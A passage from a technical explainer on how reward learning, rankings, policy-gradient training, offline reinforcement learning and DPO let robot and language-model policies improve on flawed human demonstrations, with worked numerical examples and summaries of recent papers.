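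Interpolation needs reliable end points. To find them, Li and colleagues run the network several times with random parts switched off and measure how much its outputs vary. A state counts as reliable if its score varies less than the score of the most uncertain demonstrated state. They also replace most interpolated scores with zero early in training, then phase the interpolated scores in gradually. When they skipped this step on a task where a robot picks up an object, the network became overconfident and the policy failed.

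In a simple grid world, the demonstrator could move only along rows and columns and needed 32 steps. The robot could also move diagonally and could finish in 24. The new method averaged 25.2 steps, and every other method averaged more than 32. In a maze where the demonstrator could accelerate only gently, the demonstrations averaged 264 steps. The new method needed about 100 and the earlier progress-based method 113, so most of the improvement in the maze came from ignoring the demonstrator's actions. In the grid world, by contrast, interpolation was essential.

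Li and colleagues also trained a policy in simulation on 550 joystick demonstrations of picking up a cube, then ran it on a real WidowX robot arm. The clone took 100 seconds, while the new policy took 12. They describe this as ten times faster, though by their figures it is about eight times faster. The task was fairly easy, with the cube in one of three fixed positions and the gripper always pointing down.

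SSRR (Self-Supervised Reward Regression, 2021), one of the methods they compared, also uses the amount of injected noise to measure quality. On an object-pushing task, it failed to learn a successful policy from constrained demonstrations. The difficulty resembles the one with the driver's habit, because the slow, one-axis movement appears most purely in the runs without noise.

The progress score also relies on the strong assumption that being closer to the end of a task means doing better. This holds for tasks with a clear goal state, and Li and colleagues leave tasks without one to future work. Reaching the end of an essay or a conversation sooner, for example, doesn't necessarily make it better.

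### How accurate the learned reward has to be

Brown and colleagues give a sufficient condition for beating the demonstrator in the D-REX paper. They prove it for discounted returns, and the same argument works for a task of $H$ steps. Suppose the learned reward differs from the true reward by at most $\Delta$ in any state. The score of a trajectory then differs from its true return by at most $H\Delta$. The best policy $\pi^*$ has an average score of at least $J(\pi^*) - H\Delta$. If reinforcement learning finds a policy whose score is at most $\eta$ below the highest possible, that policy's true return is at least $J(\pi^*) - 2H\Delta - \eta$. It therefore beats the demonstrator whenever

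$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_D) > 2H\Delta + \eta.$$

The left-hand side is the demonstrator's shortfall. For the two-route driver it is 4.8, so with perfect optimisation an error below 2.4 on each route is enough. The condition is stricter than necessary here, because the quick route still ranks first until the errors reach 3. On a 100-step task, a shortfall of 10 from the best policy allows an error of 0.05 per step, while a shortfall of 1 allows only 0.005. It is therefore hard to improve on an almost perfect demonstrator with a slightly wrong reward, which fits the results on Atari.

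The condition is of little use as a practical test because $\Delta$ is the largest error over all states, including those that appear in no demonstration, and we can't measure it without the true reward. A score learned from rankings also has no fixed scale, so we would first have to find the scale on which it comes closest to the true reward. The theorem explains why extrapolation can work, but whether it will work for a given reward model depends on how the model scores states outside its training data.

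Rankings reduce this uncertainty in ways demonstrations alone can't. Brown and colleagues describe a choice between three actions where the expert always takes the first. A reward of 1 for the first action and 0 for the others explains this behaviour perfectly, even if the third action is far worse than the second. If the first action later becomes impossible, the learned reward gives no reason to choose the second over the third. Ranking one example of each action would show that the second is better.

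Brown and colleagues also calculate how quickly comparisons narrow down the possibilities. If each comparison is a random test that about half of the wrong reward functions fail, $k$ comparisons leave a fraction $1/2^k$ of them, and seven remove more than 99%. Real comparisons are much less informative, because comparisons between similar trajectories tend to rule out the same wrong rewards. Brown and colleagues say that random tests of this kind are infeasible in practice, and use noisy runs to get as much variety as they can.

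### Two rewards that fit the same ranking

A ranking of demonstrations can fit more than one reward. In a simplified version of Pong, for example, the first player to reach 21 points wins. Suppose that three demonstrations are all defeats, and that the better players held out longer. The reward could then be points won minus points lost, or it could be the length of the game.

| Game | Points won minus lost | Length in steps |
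|---|---|---|
| Demonstration A (worst) | −16 | 1,000 |
| Demonstration B | −11 | 2,000 |
| Demonstration C (best) | −6 | 3,000 |
| Quick win, not demonstrated | +21 | 1,500 |
| Endless rally, not demonstrated | 0 | 10,000 |

Both rewards rank the demonstrations A, B, C from worst to best, so no number of comparisons among these three can distinguish the two rewards. They differ sharply on games outside the demonstrations. The points reward ranks the quick win as the best game in the table, while the length reward ranks it below two of the defeats. Training a policy on the length reward would push it to keep the ball in play indefinitely.

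Something like this may explain the real Pong results, in which T-REX learned to favour long games without a clear result. D-REX also did worse on Pong than a crude reward of 1 for every step survived, though it beat that reward in every other game.

Different demonstrations could help, but more of the same wouldn't. If a long game lost by 16 points ranks below a short game lost by 6, length can no longer explain the ranking. The demonstrations don't have to include a win, as long as they separate the features that matter from those that happen to accompany them. Collecting comparisons while the policy trains could also help, because a judge would eventually see an endless rally and rank it. The earlier method, which used 3,400 comparisons during training, scored 19 on Pong, but its demonstrations were better and its comparisons came from the true score rather than from people.

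### Demonstrators with different strengths

Kim and colleagues analyse how much a varied group of flawed demonstrators can reveal about the reward. Their method needs an upper limit on how far each demonstrator's return falls short of the best possible. It keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within their limit, so each new demonstrator either shrinks the set of remaining rewards or leaves it unchanged.

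They prove two guarantees, both assuming that the stated limits are true. The first is that the surviving rewards are nearly right if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has a small limit. The second doesn't require a near-optimal demonstrator, but for every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator's limit must be tight enough to exclude it. A very loose limit excludes nothing, so the limits have to be tight as well as true.

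The second guarantee explains the result of an experiment in a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals, each of which moves the traveller elsewhere. Each demonstrator knew how to handle one portal and ignored the rest. Only one in 20 handled any given portal correctly, so a method that rewards frequent behaviour learned the opposite of the correct behaviour. Kim and colleagues measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best possible under the learned reward, where 0 would be ideal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall fell from 0.564 to 0.550 for maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and from 0.389 to 0.043 for the new method. Ranking would help little here, because the demonstrators are equally good at different things.

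A smaller experiment with the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B gave a similar result. Each of five demonstrators used one of five arithmetic tools correctly and the other four incorrectly. Kim and colleagues tested how often the learned reward model preferred a perfect answer to one with about one error. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, below the 50% expected by chance, while the new method rose from 64% with one demonstrator to 75% with five. The researchers did not train a policy on the learned preferences.

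Kim and colleagues also show that a ranking-based method can go wrong even when every comparison is correct. Suppose action A has a true reward of 1, and actions B and C have a true reward of 0. One demonstrator always takes A, two others take A 5% of the time and B 95% of the time, and a fourth always takes C. The comparisons rank each of the first three above the fourth. If the candidate rewards can't be negative and must add up to 1, the Bradley–Terry fit gives the entire reward to B, because B accounts for most of the higher-ranked demonstrators' actions. A policy trained on this reward would always take B and get a true reward of 0.

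The example depends on the fixed total and on two missing comparisons, between the first demonstrator and each of the two in the middle. Adding them makes the fit assign the entire reward to A. A complete ranking, as in the T-REX experiments, would include both, but people who judge only some pairs may leave out the ones that matter.

The new method avoids this error but requires knowing each demonstrator's limit in advance. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these limits may be unknown, and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking the results on separate data. Even tight limits can't exclude a constant reward, because all behaviour is equally good under it and no demonstrator falls short. They therefore choose the remaining reward that most separates the demonstrators from a policy known to be much worse, such as random action. This step uses the same kind of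 contrast as D-REX, but only among rewards that satisfy every demonstrator's limit.

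## How re-scoring trajectories changes a policy

A reward model that ranks trajectories correctly changes a policy only when a training algorithm uses its scores. The fourth claim in the argument is that this training leads the policy to the better trajectories. Experiments with games and robots test this fairly cleanly, because most of them take the reward from fixed rules, a simulator or a person's verdict on each attempt, so errors in a learned reward model have little effect on the results.

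### From one score to many probabilities

The algorithm needs to turn a single number for a whole run into a change for every action in it. Since $\nabla P_\pi(\tau) = P_\pi(\tau)\,\nabla \log P_\pi(\tau)$, the gradient of the average return is the average of $R(\tau)\,\nabla \log P_\pi(\tau)$ over the policy's own trajectories. Only the policy's own factors in $P_\pi(\tau)$ change during training, so only their logarithms remain in the gradient. We can also subtract any constant $b$ from the return. Probabilities always sum to 1, so $\nabla \log P_\pi(\tau)$ averages to zero and the subtraction leaves the average gradient unchanged. The result is

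$$\nabla J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Big[\big(R(\tau) - b\big)\sum_{h=1}^{H} \nabla \log \pi(a_h \mid s_h)\Big].$$

The constant $b$ is the baseline, usually an estimate of the policy's current average return, and $R(\tau) - b$ is the trajectory's advantage. For comparison, behavioural cloning moves the policy in the direction

$$-\nabla L_{BC}(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} 1 \cdot \sum_{h=1}^{H} \nabla \log \pi(a_h^i \mid s_h^i).$$

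The cloning gradient and the policy gradient have the same inner sum. Cloning weights each of the demonstrator's trajectories by 1, whereas the policy gradient weights each of the policy's own trajectories by its advantage.

Suppose the driver's clone, which takes the quick route 20% of the time, makes ten trips, two quick and eight slow. The average return is 5.2, so a quick trip has an advantage of 4.8 and a slow trip an advantage of −1.2. Each quick trip pushes up the number behind the quick route by 4.8 × 0.8 = 3.84. Each slow trip also pushes it up, by 1.2 × 0.2 = 0.24, because making the slow route less likely makes the quick one more likely. The average push over the ten trips is 0.96, the same slope as in the earlier formula. If we cloned these ten trips instead, the two quick trips would each push the number up by 0.8 and the eight slow trips would each push it down by 0.2. These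 pushes cancel, so the policy doesn't change.

The baseline matters because both returns are positive. Without it, every trip would make its own route more likely, and the quick route would gain only on average, because its higher return produces larger updates. About 11% of batches of ten trips contain no quick trip, and such a batch would move the policy towards the slow route. With the batch average as the baseline, all ten advantages in that batch are zero, so the policy doesn't change.

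### A comparison with cloning the successes

*World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of update to train a robot arm without real-world practice. The policy is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. A second network, trained on robot videos, predicts what the camera would see after each movement, so the policy can practise inside the predicted video for up to 40 steps. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, then assigns the predicted video a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure.

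The algorithm is again GRPO, with a group of eight attempts from the same starting image. It calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the attempt's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight succeed, each success gets an advantage of about 1.62 and each failure about −0.54. Every action in an attempt receives the same advantage, so a good grasp in a failed attempt becomes less likely. Over many attempts, the grasp should still become more likely if attempts containing it succeed more often. The algorithm also limits each update. For instance, it stops reinforcing an action once the action's probability has risen by 28%.

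Sharma and colleagues compared this with a simpler use of the same predicted videos. They let the original clone act in them for as many steps as reinforcement learning used, kept the attempts that a vision-language model judged successful, and trained the clone further on these attempts mixed with the original demonstrations. The table shows percentage success rates on a real robot, from five sets of ten trials.

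| Task | Original clone | Cloning the successes | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40 | 30 | 58 |
| Close the drawer | 62 | 60 | 62 |
| Put the eggplant in the blue sink | 4 | 10 | 72 |
| Put the eggplant in the yellow basket | 8 | 17 | 78 |

The eggplant tasks strongly support claim 4. The cloned policy occasionally succeeded at them, and after reinforcement learning it usually did, even though the reinforcement learning training set didn't include these exact tasks. It is less certain why reinforcement learning did better than cloning only the successful attempts. It may be because reinforcement learning also learned from failures, or because it kept generating new attempts as the policy improved, while the other method had only one round of selection.

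### The best policy under a KL penalty

Sharma and colleagues trained without a KL penalty. With one, we can calculate where training should end. For a single choice, the objective is

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,\hat r(a) - \beta \sum_a \pi(a) \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{ref}(a)}.$$

Now define a new policy by multiplying each reference probability by $e^{\hat r(a)/\beta}$ and dividing by the total, $Z$, so that the results sum to 1:

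$$\pi_\beta(a) = \frac{\pi_{ref}(a)\, e^{\hat r(a)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $\hat r(a) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\beta(a)}{\pi_{ref}(a)} + \beta \log Z$. If we put this into the objective, the reference probabilities cancel and leave

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi = \pi_\beta$, so $\pi_\beta$ is the optimum.

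For the driver's clone with $\beta = 2$, the gap of 6 between the routes multiplies the odds of the quick route by $e^{6/2}$, or about 20. The odds rise from 1:4 to about 5:1, and the probability from 0.2 to 0.83. The new policy averages 9.0 before the penalty and 7.14 after it, compared with 5.2 for the unchanged clone. A policy that always takes the quick route has a larger penalty and scores 6.78 after it.

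If the clone took the quick route only 0.1% of the time, the same calculation would raise its probability from 0.001 to 0.02. Lowering $\beta$ to 1 would raise it to 0.29 instead. These figures describe the end of training, and an algorithm that samples from the policy would still have to make about 1,000 trips before the first quick one. A third route that the clone never took would stay at zero probability for any $\beta$, even with a return of 1,000, because the calculation multiplies the clone's probability.

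The size of the reward gap also matters. When judges preferred the quick route in three comparisons out of four, the reward model learned a gap of only 1.1. At $\beta = 2$, that raises the clone's probability of taking the quick route from 0.2 to 0.30 instead of 0.83, even though the model ranks the routes correctly.

A task with many steps leaves more room for new behaviour. Suppose the clone takes the best action 20% of the time at each of ten steps. It would make a perfect run about once in ten million attempts, and quite possibly no demonstrator ever made one. But training can raise the probability of each good action separately, without waiting for all ten to occur together. It can therefore produce trajectories that nobody demonstrated when the clone sometimes takes each action in them.

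### Picking the best sample and weighting the data

Best-of-N sampling, which Wagenmaker and colleagues used on their robots, does not change the policy, only how the system selects from its samples. If the policy takes the quick route with probability $p$, a system that picks the best of $N$ sampled routes takes it with probability $1 - (1-p)^N$.

| Clone's quick-route probability | Optimum at β = 2 | Best of 8 | Best of 20 |
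|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.008 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the better action starts with probability 0.2, picking the best of eight samples has almost the same effect as training with $\beta = 2$. Best-of-N sampling can multiply a rare action's probability by at most $N$, since the action has only $N$ chances to appear. It also uses only the ranking of the samples, so a reward gap of 0.1 has the same effect as a gap of 6. To get the improvement, a developer has to generate $N$ samples at every use, whereas training is done once.

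Advantage-weighted cloning reaches the same optimum from recorded data. It keeps the cloning loss but multiplies each example's term by $e^{\mathrm{Adv}/\beta}$, where $\mathrm{Adv}$ is the advantage of the recorded action. With the driver's 100 trips and $\beta = 2$, each of the 20 quick trips gets a weight of $e^{2.4} \approx 11.0$, and each of the 80 slow trips gets $e^{-0.6} \approx 0.55$. The quick trips then account for 220 of the total weight of 264, or 83%. The method needs no new trips, and it cannot make errors by trying actions it has no data for.

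However, its weights are never negative, so a bad trajectory can only count for less. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes weighted methods as a kind of filtered imitation, because they discard or heavily discount much of the data. In the driver's case, the 100 weighted trips give about as precise an estimate as 28 equally weighted ones.

### Joining the good parts of poor trajectories

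Offline reinforcement learning can do more with recorded data than select from it. Suppose a trip has two legs. From the depot to the market, the main road earns 5 and the lane earns 1. From the market to the shop, the ring road earns 5 and the alley earns 1. We have two recorded trips:

| Trip | First leg | Second leg | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Main road (5) | Alley (1) | 6 |
| B | Lane (1) | Ring road (5) | 6 |

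A clone of both trips chooses at random on each leg and averages 6. Selecting trips by return doesn't help, because the two are equal, and a return-conditioned policy set to 10 has no example to follow. Offline reinforcement learning instead estimates $Q(s,a)$, the return from state $s$ onwards if the policy takes action $a$ and then acts as well as it can:

$$Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

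where $s'$ is the next state. Working backwards, the ring road has a value of 5 and the alley 1, so reaching the market is worth 5. The main road is therefore worth 5 + 5 = 10, and the lane 1 + 5 = 6. The resulting policy takes the main road and then the ring road and gets 10. Researchers call this "stitching". It works here because both trips pass through the market, and it could not work if they had no state in common.

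Like AggreVaTe, advantage-weighted cloning scores each choice as if the demonstrator will make all later ones, so a single round can miss such improvements. In the earlier variant where the quick route has a second junction, suppose the driver turns correctly there one time in ten, for a return of 10, and otherwise gets 2. The quick route then averages 2.8, which is worse than the slow route's 4, so one round with $\beta = 2$ makes the quick route less likely to be chosen at the depot. But that round also raises the probability of the correct turn from 10% to 86%. If we re-evaluate the quick route under this new policy, it is worth about 8.9, and a second round favours it.

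The main danger is an action with little data. If the driver took the ferry once and happened to get 20, its estimated value is 20, and choosing the action with the highest estimate favours such errors. Conservative methods subtract a penalty that shrinks as an action appears more often in the data. With an illustrative penalty of $20/\sqrt{n}$ for an action seen $n$ times, the ferry's value drops from 20 to 0, while the value of a quick route seen 20 times drops from 10 to about 5.5, so the policy chooses the quick route.

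### When cloning is enough

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, asked whether the extra machinery is worthwhile when the demonstrations are already good. Their theory covers tasks where the total return is at most 1, such as those with a single reward for success. A number $C$ measures how well the data cover the best policy. It is the smallest number such that the best policy takes no action in any state more than $C$ times as often as the data do, so $C = 1$ means that the data come from the best policy itself. With $S$ states and $N$ recorded steps, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds on the shortfall from the best policy are

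$$\text{cloning: } \frac{(C-1)H}{2} + \frac{SH}{N}, \qquad \text{offline RL: } \sqrt{\frac{C S H}{N}} + \frac{C S H}{N}.$$

The first term for cloning bounds the demonstrator's own shortfall, and no amount of data reduces it. Both terms for offline reinforcement learning (RL) go to zero as data grows, but the square-root term shrinks slowly. With 50 states, 100 steps and $C = 1.001$, a million recorded steps give a bound of 0.055 for cloning and 0.076 for offline RL. With 100 million steps, the bounds are 0.050 for cloning and 0.007 for offline RL. These bounds are guarantees rather than predictions of performance, but they suggest why cloning can do better than offline RL on small, nearly perfect data sets and worse on large ones.

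When $C$ is 1, a version of the lower bound from Rajaraman and colleagues applies to every offline method, so offline reinforcement learning can't beat cloning in the worst case. But $C$ can be above 1 even with an ideal demonstrator, if the robot later starts from different positions than the demonstrations did.

According to Kumar and colleagues, tasks with few critical states also favour reinforcement learning, even with expert data. A state is non-critical if a large set of actions there are all nearly as good as the best one. In a wide corridor, many directions lead to the far end, and a robot approaching a cup can take many paths. States at a narrow doorway, or at the moment of grasping, are critical because only a few actions will work. Rewards let the algorithm learn quickly that many actions in the corridor are acceptable, whereas a clone is still trained to reproduce the expert's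 particular mixture of directions. If a run contains about one critical state on average, and the data cover every state, some offline methods have guarantees at least as good as cloning's. Where any wrong step is fatal, as on a cliff edge, every state is critical and this advantage disappears.

In experiments, they used conservative Q-learning (CQL), a widely used offline method. Three simulated robot tasks give the clearest comparison, with success rates in per cent:

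| Task | Clone, expert data | CQL, expert data, untuned | CQL, expert data, tuned | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, then grasp | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 | 92.4 |
| Close, open, then grasp | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Pick, place, open, then grasp | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 | 85.7 |

The noisy data came from a version of the scripted expert that sometimes failed, and the data sets were the same size. A method that uses rewards can do better with worse demonstrations because they show what happens off the expert's path and which actions lead to failure. For cloning, the usual advice is instead to collect the cleanest demonstrations possible.

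Without careful tuning, CQL was no better overall than cloning. Even with tuning, its results on expert data were mixed on other tasks. In a large maze, cloning succeeded 5% of the time and CQL never did. On opening a door from human demonstrations, cloning scored 86% and CQL 79%. These comparisons favour cloning somewhat, because Kumar and colleagues reported its best checkpoint. On seven Atari games with noisy data, CQL also clearly beat a method that improves a clone for only one round, which fits the argument about repeated rounds.

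### Stopping early

If re-scoring can't raise the probability of an action that the policy never takes, one solution is to start from a policy that gives every action some probability. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind presented in 2017, started from random play and learned from games against itself, using no human games. The rules of Go supplied the reward, a win or a loss, so training didn't depend on a learned reward model that could be wrong. AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Scores alone can therefore take a policy past human demonstrations when the score is exact and practice games are easy to generate.

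Random play works less well for robots. In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to stack blocks, but its random movements almost never grasped a block. Reinforcement learning without demonstrations had a 0% success rate even for a stack of two. The researchers therefore recorded 100 demonstrations in virtual reality and added the cloning loss to the reinforcement learning objective, so each update followed both gradients.

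Without the cloning loss, when the algorithm had the demonstrations only as data, it got stuck in a different way. The reward at each moment depended on how many blocks were in place. On the four-block task, the arm learned to place one more block and then paused. Placing another could raise the reward, but it could also knock over the blocks already there. Suppose a successful attempt adds 1 to the reward and a failed one subtracts 1, and the arm succeeds 20% of the time. An attempt then changes the reward by 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so training makes attempts rarer, and the arm never gets the practice that would raise its success rate above 50%. Its policy is a local optimum, where every small change lowers the return although a much better policy exists.

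Reinforcement learning can also settle on poor behaviour, and here imitation fixed the problem. The cloning loss kept pushing the arm to continue the stack while attempts did not yet earn a reward. With this loss added to reinforcement learning, the arm stacked four blocks 91% of the time, compared with 0% for cloning alone and for cloning followed by ordinary reinforcement learning. It stacked six blocks 32% of the time when some practice attempts started from the middle of a demonstration, but this figure comes from a single training run.

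A permanent cloning loss would keep training the arm to copy the demonstrators' mistakes. Nair and colleagues therefore applied the loss only where the critic, a network that estimates the return of each action, estimated a higher return for the demonstrated action than for the arm's own. As the arm improves, this filter switches the loss off. The filter sped up learning on three blocks but gave mixed results on taller stacks. In a puck-sliding task, the method learned a much better policy than cloning did, even though only 7 of the 100 demonstrations succeeded.

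### Starting from poor advice

Cloning followed by reinforcement learning failed in the block experiments because the critic started untrained. Its wrong estimates produced wrong advantages, so the first updates destroyed what the arm had learned from the demonstrations. Kadkol and Wong (2026) studied this problem using advice whose faults they could control in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*.

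Kadkol and Wong had a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, write a small program to play a grid game. The player has to find a key, unlock a door, drop the key and fetch a box from the next room, and gets a reward only at the end. The program solved the game. They then replaced one or two of its skills, such as walking to the door, with random actions, and used the damaged program to give a learner a head start.

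One method trained the learner's $Q$ estimates directly on the program's successful runs, so the learner began by preferring the program's actions, including the bad ones. The other, value warmstart, gave the learner only estimates of how promising each situation was. This method cloned the program, ran the clone, recorded the return that followed each situation, and gave every action in a situation the same starting value. For the two-route driver, both routes would start at 5.2, so the learner would have no initial preference between them.

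The direct method started well, fell to almost zero between 500,000 and a million steps, and recovered to between 0.4 and 0.7 by two million steps when one skill was damaged. Value warmstart had no such collapse. Some results with it were as follows, where the best possible return is close to 1 and an unaided learner stayed near zero:

| Random skill | Return of the advice alone | Learner with value warmstart |
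|---|---|---|
| Picking up the key, or opening the door | About 0.88 | About 0.9 after 500,000 steps |
| Walking to the door | About 0.56 | Similar, with a short delay |
| Finding the box | About 0.2 | Similar, but only near the end of training |

The learner can therefore far exceed its adviser, and the quality of the advice mainly affects how long this takes. When the adviser acted randomly both in walking to the door and in finding the box, the learner levelled off at around 0.6. Acting randomly is a mild fault, however, because every action still gets tried occasionally, which preserves coverage. The experiment did not include an adviser that always walked away from the box, which would more closely resemble the driver with a settled habit. The learner also followed the advice on some of its practice steps, so the starting values don't account for all of its improvement.

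### A reward that starts in agreement with the clone

Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, avoid the early collapse by choosing a reward under which the clone is already optimal. They run the formula for the KL-penalised optimum backwards. Instead of asking which policy is best for a given reward, they ask which reward makes the clone the best policy, and get

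$$\hat r(s, a) = \alpha\big[\log \pi_{BC}(a \mid s) - \log p(a \mid s)\big],$$

where $p$ is a uniform policy and $\alpha$ sets the scale. Demonstrated actions get a positive reward in familiar states, and other actions there get a negative one. The design of the network makes the reward close to zero in states unlike any demonstration. Practice can then teach the robot to return to familiar states after a slip, which plain cloning can't do.

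Scherer and colleagues applied this to $\pi_{0.5}$, a VLA model they had fine-tuned on demonstrations of six simulated tasks. They kept the large model fixed, trained a small second policy with the new reward, and averaged the two policies' movements. Success on threading, which requires precise insertion, rose from 14% to 92%, and success reached at least 90% on five of the six tasks. In their ICML 2026 abstract, they claim an improvement on all six tasks, but the full paper's "maintains or improves" is more accurate, since performance on the long Nut Assembly task did not improve significantly.

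Methods that trained on success alone often lost the cloned policy's skill at first. One fell from almost perfect to roughly 10% success on a task within 50,000 steps, and another took about 300,000 steps to recover its starting performance. A competing method, ResFit, was more stable and did better than the new method on one task.

Scherer and colleagues also compared practice with further demonstrations. A real robot had to use a rounded tip to push a cube along a marked track, and the cube easily slipped off the tip. After about 28 minutes of practice, or 50,000 steps, the robot was close to perfect. Training the clone on 50,000 additional steps of expert demonstrations instead gave a success rate of about 50%.

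These large gains are reductions in the copying error. For the driver with $\alpha = 1$, the slow route's reward is $\ln 4$ higher than the quick one's, as it was under maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Scherer and colleagues acknowledge that their method will reinforce suboptimal behaviour such as hesitation. The reward can correct the driver's habit only if it contains information that his choices don't.

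### Practice with an outside measure of success

$\pi^*_{0.6}$, a model that Amin and colleagues trained at the company Physical Intelligence, gets such information from people, who label each attempt as a success or a failure. (The star in the name doesn't mean that the policy is optimal.) The reward is −1 for every step, 0 at the end of a successful attempt, and a large negative number at the end of a failed one. The return of a successful attempt is therefore minus the number of steps it took, so hesitation lowers the return even if the robot finishes the job.

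A second network, the value function, looks at the camera images and the instruction and predicts this return. The training algorithm compares its predictions at two moments to find the advantage of the actions in between:

$$\mathrm{Adv} = \underbrace{r_h + \dots + r_{h+n-1}}_{\text{reward over } n \text{ steps}} + V(s_{h+n}) - V(s_h).$$

Suppose the network predicts 100 more steps, and ten steps later it predicts 80. The advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10, so the robot saved ten steps. If it predicts 95 instead, the advantage is −5, perhaps because the robot dropped a sleeve. A good fold early in a failed attempt can still count as good, unlike in World-Gymnast, where all actions in an attempt share one score.

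Amin and colleagues add the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the model's input, depending on whether the advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, rather than using the advantages to weight the gradient. They train the model to predict the recorded actions in both cases. When the robot is in use, the input always contains "Advantage: positive". This is still cloning on all the data, but the model learns to tell good actions from bad ones. The method resembles the return-conditioned policy, except that the label depends on predicted average returns rather than on how one attempt ended, so a lucky ferry trip misleads the model less. With a threshold of zero, all the driver's quick trips count as positive and his slow ones as negative, and the policy takes the quick route every time.

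The full procedure, RECAP, starts with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots. For each new task, the model learns from demonstrations and then attempts the task itself. A person sometimes takes over to correct a serious mistake, and these corrections always count as positive. The researchers then retrain the value function and the policy on all the data collected for the task. They can repeat the cycle, though a single round often produced a significant improvement.

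The tests covered folding laundry, assembling cardboard boxes and making espresso with a professional machine. For espresso and varied laundry, practice more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for over two hours without interruption. Advantage conditioning also significantly outperformed a version of PPO trained on the same practice data.

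This is the most realistic of these tests, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the scores. Human corrections are new demonstrations, and they supplied some good actions that the policy might not have found on its own. Amin and colleagues say that corrections mainly fix large mistakes and help with exploration, and can't improve subtler qualities such as overall speed, so the gain in speed probably came more from the scores. The reported gains also compare the robot with its own earlier versions, so they show that it became much better than its cloned policy with practice, but not whether it works faster than the people who controlled it in the demonstrations.

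## Whether a reward model adds anything to the data

In most of the game and robot experiments, the scores contained information that the demonstrations lacked. This is less clear for a chatbot's reward model, because developers usually fit it to a fixed set of human comparisons, and they could train the policy on those comparisons directly. Yet fitting a reward model and then using reinforcement learning often gives better results. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, first released in March 2025, Swamy and colleagues ask why this happens when the extra step seems able only to lose information.

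The puzzle comes from the data processing inequality, a result in information theory. Nothing computed from a data set can contain more information about the world than the data set itself. A reward model is computed this way. Suppose judges preferred the quick route in 75 of 100 comparisons. The fitted reward model stores a gap of about 1.1 between the routes but not the number of comparisons, which indicates how reliable that gap is. Sampling new trips from the policy and scoring them with this model adds no information either, because the scores all derive from the same 100 comparisons.

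### What the inequality leaves open

Replacing cloning with reward-model training changes three things at once. The learner gets extra information, such as rankings or outcomes, that cloning does not use. It trains on fresh samples from its own policy. It may also have a simpler function to learn from the human data, if judging a trip plan is easier than making one.

The inequality doesn't rule out a benefit from extra information. The driver's recorded trips show only that he prefers the slow route, while the comparisons show that judges prefer the quick one. Swamy and colleagues mainly study two methods that use the same comparisons, so extra information can't explain any difference between the two methods. Their results therefore don't imply that a clone of the driver could match a policy trained on the judges' comparisons.

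Fresh samples can also add information if something outside the data set scores them. When a program runs code a model has written, or a person labels a robot's attempt as a failure, the result is a new measurement. The puzzle arises only when the scores come from a model fitted to data the policy could have learned from directly.

### When both methods give the same policy

The direct method in this comparison is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), from 2023, which uses the policy itself as the reward model. If we rearrange the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, an answer's reward equals $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)}$, plus a term that is the same for all answers to a prompt. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and minimises

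$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y^- \mid x)}\right),$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred answer and $y^-$ the other.

With the driver's clone as the reference policy and $\beta = 2$, training against the fitted gap of $\ln 3$ raised the probability of the quick route from 0.2 to 0.30. DPO instead looks for the probability $p$ that satisfies

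$$2 \ln \frac{p/0.2}{(1-p)/0.8} = \ln 3.$$

This gives odds of $\sqrt{3}/4$, or about 0.43, and again $p = 0.30$.

Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods are equivalent under certain assumptions. Every scoring rule the reward model can represent must correspond to a policy the policy network can represent, and vice versa. Every stage of the optimisation must be exact. If there is a reference policy, the best solutions to the direct training problem must also be policies the network can represent. The result holds for any number of comparisons, however poorly they cover the possible answers.

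The proof is that both methods minimise the same loss over the same set of scoring rules, so they find the same rule. Reinforcement learning then only converts that rule into its corresponding policy. Under these assumptions, neither fresh samples nor a separate reward model can improve the result.

SPIN (self-play fine-tuning, 2024) builds comparisons without a judge by treating each demonstrated answer as better than one the model wrote itself. In a related theorem, Swamy and colleagues show that a linear version of SPIN has the same average gradient as SFT. The model's own answers contribute only the average of $\nabla \log \pi$ over the policy's samples. This average is zero, which is also why a baseline leaves the average policy gradient unchanged, so the only term left is the one that raises the probability of the demonstrations.

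This theorem holds for any policy class, but it doesn't cover the usual version of SPIN, which passes the difference between the two answers through a logistic function.
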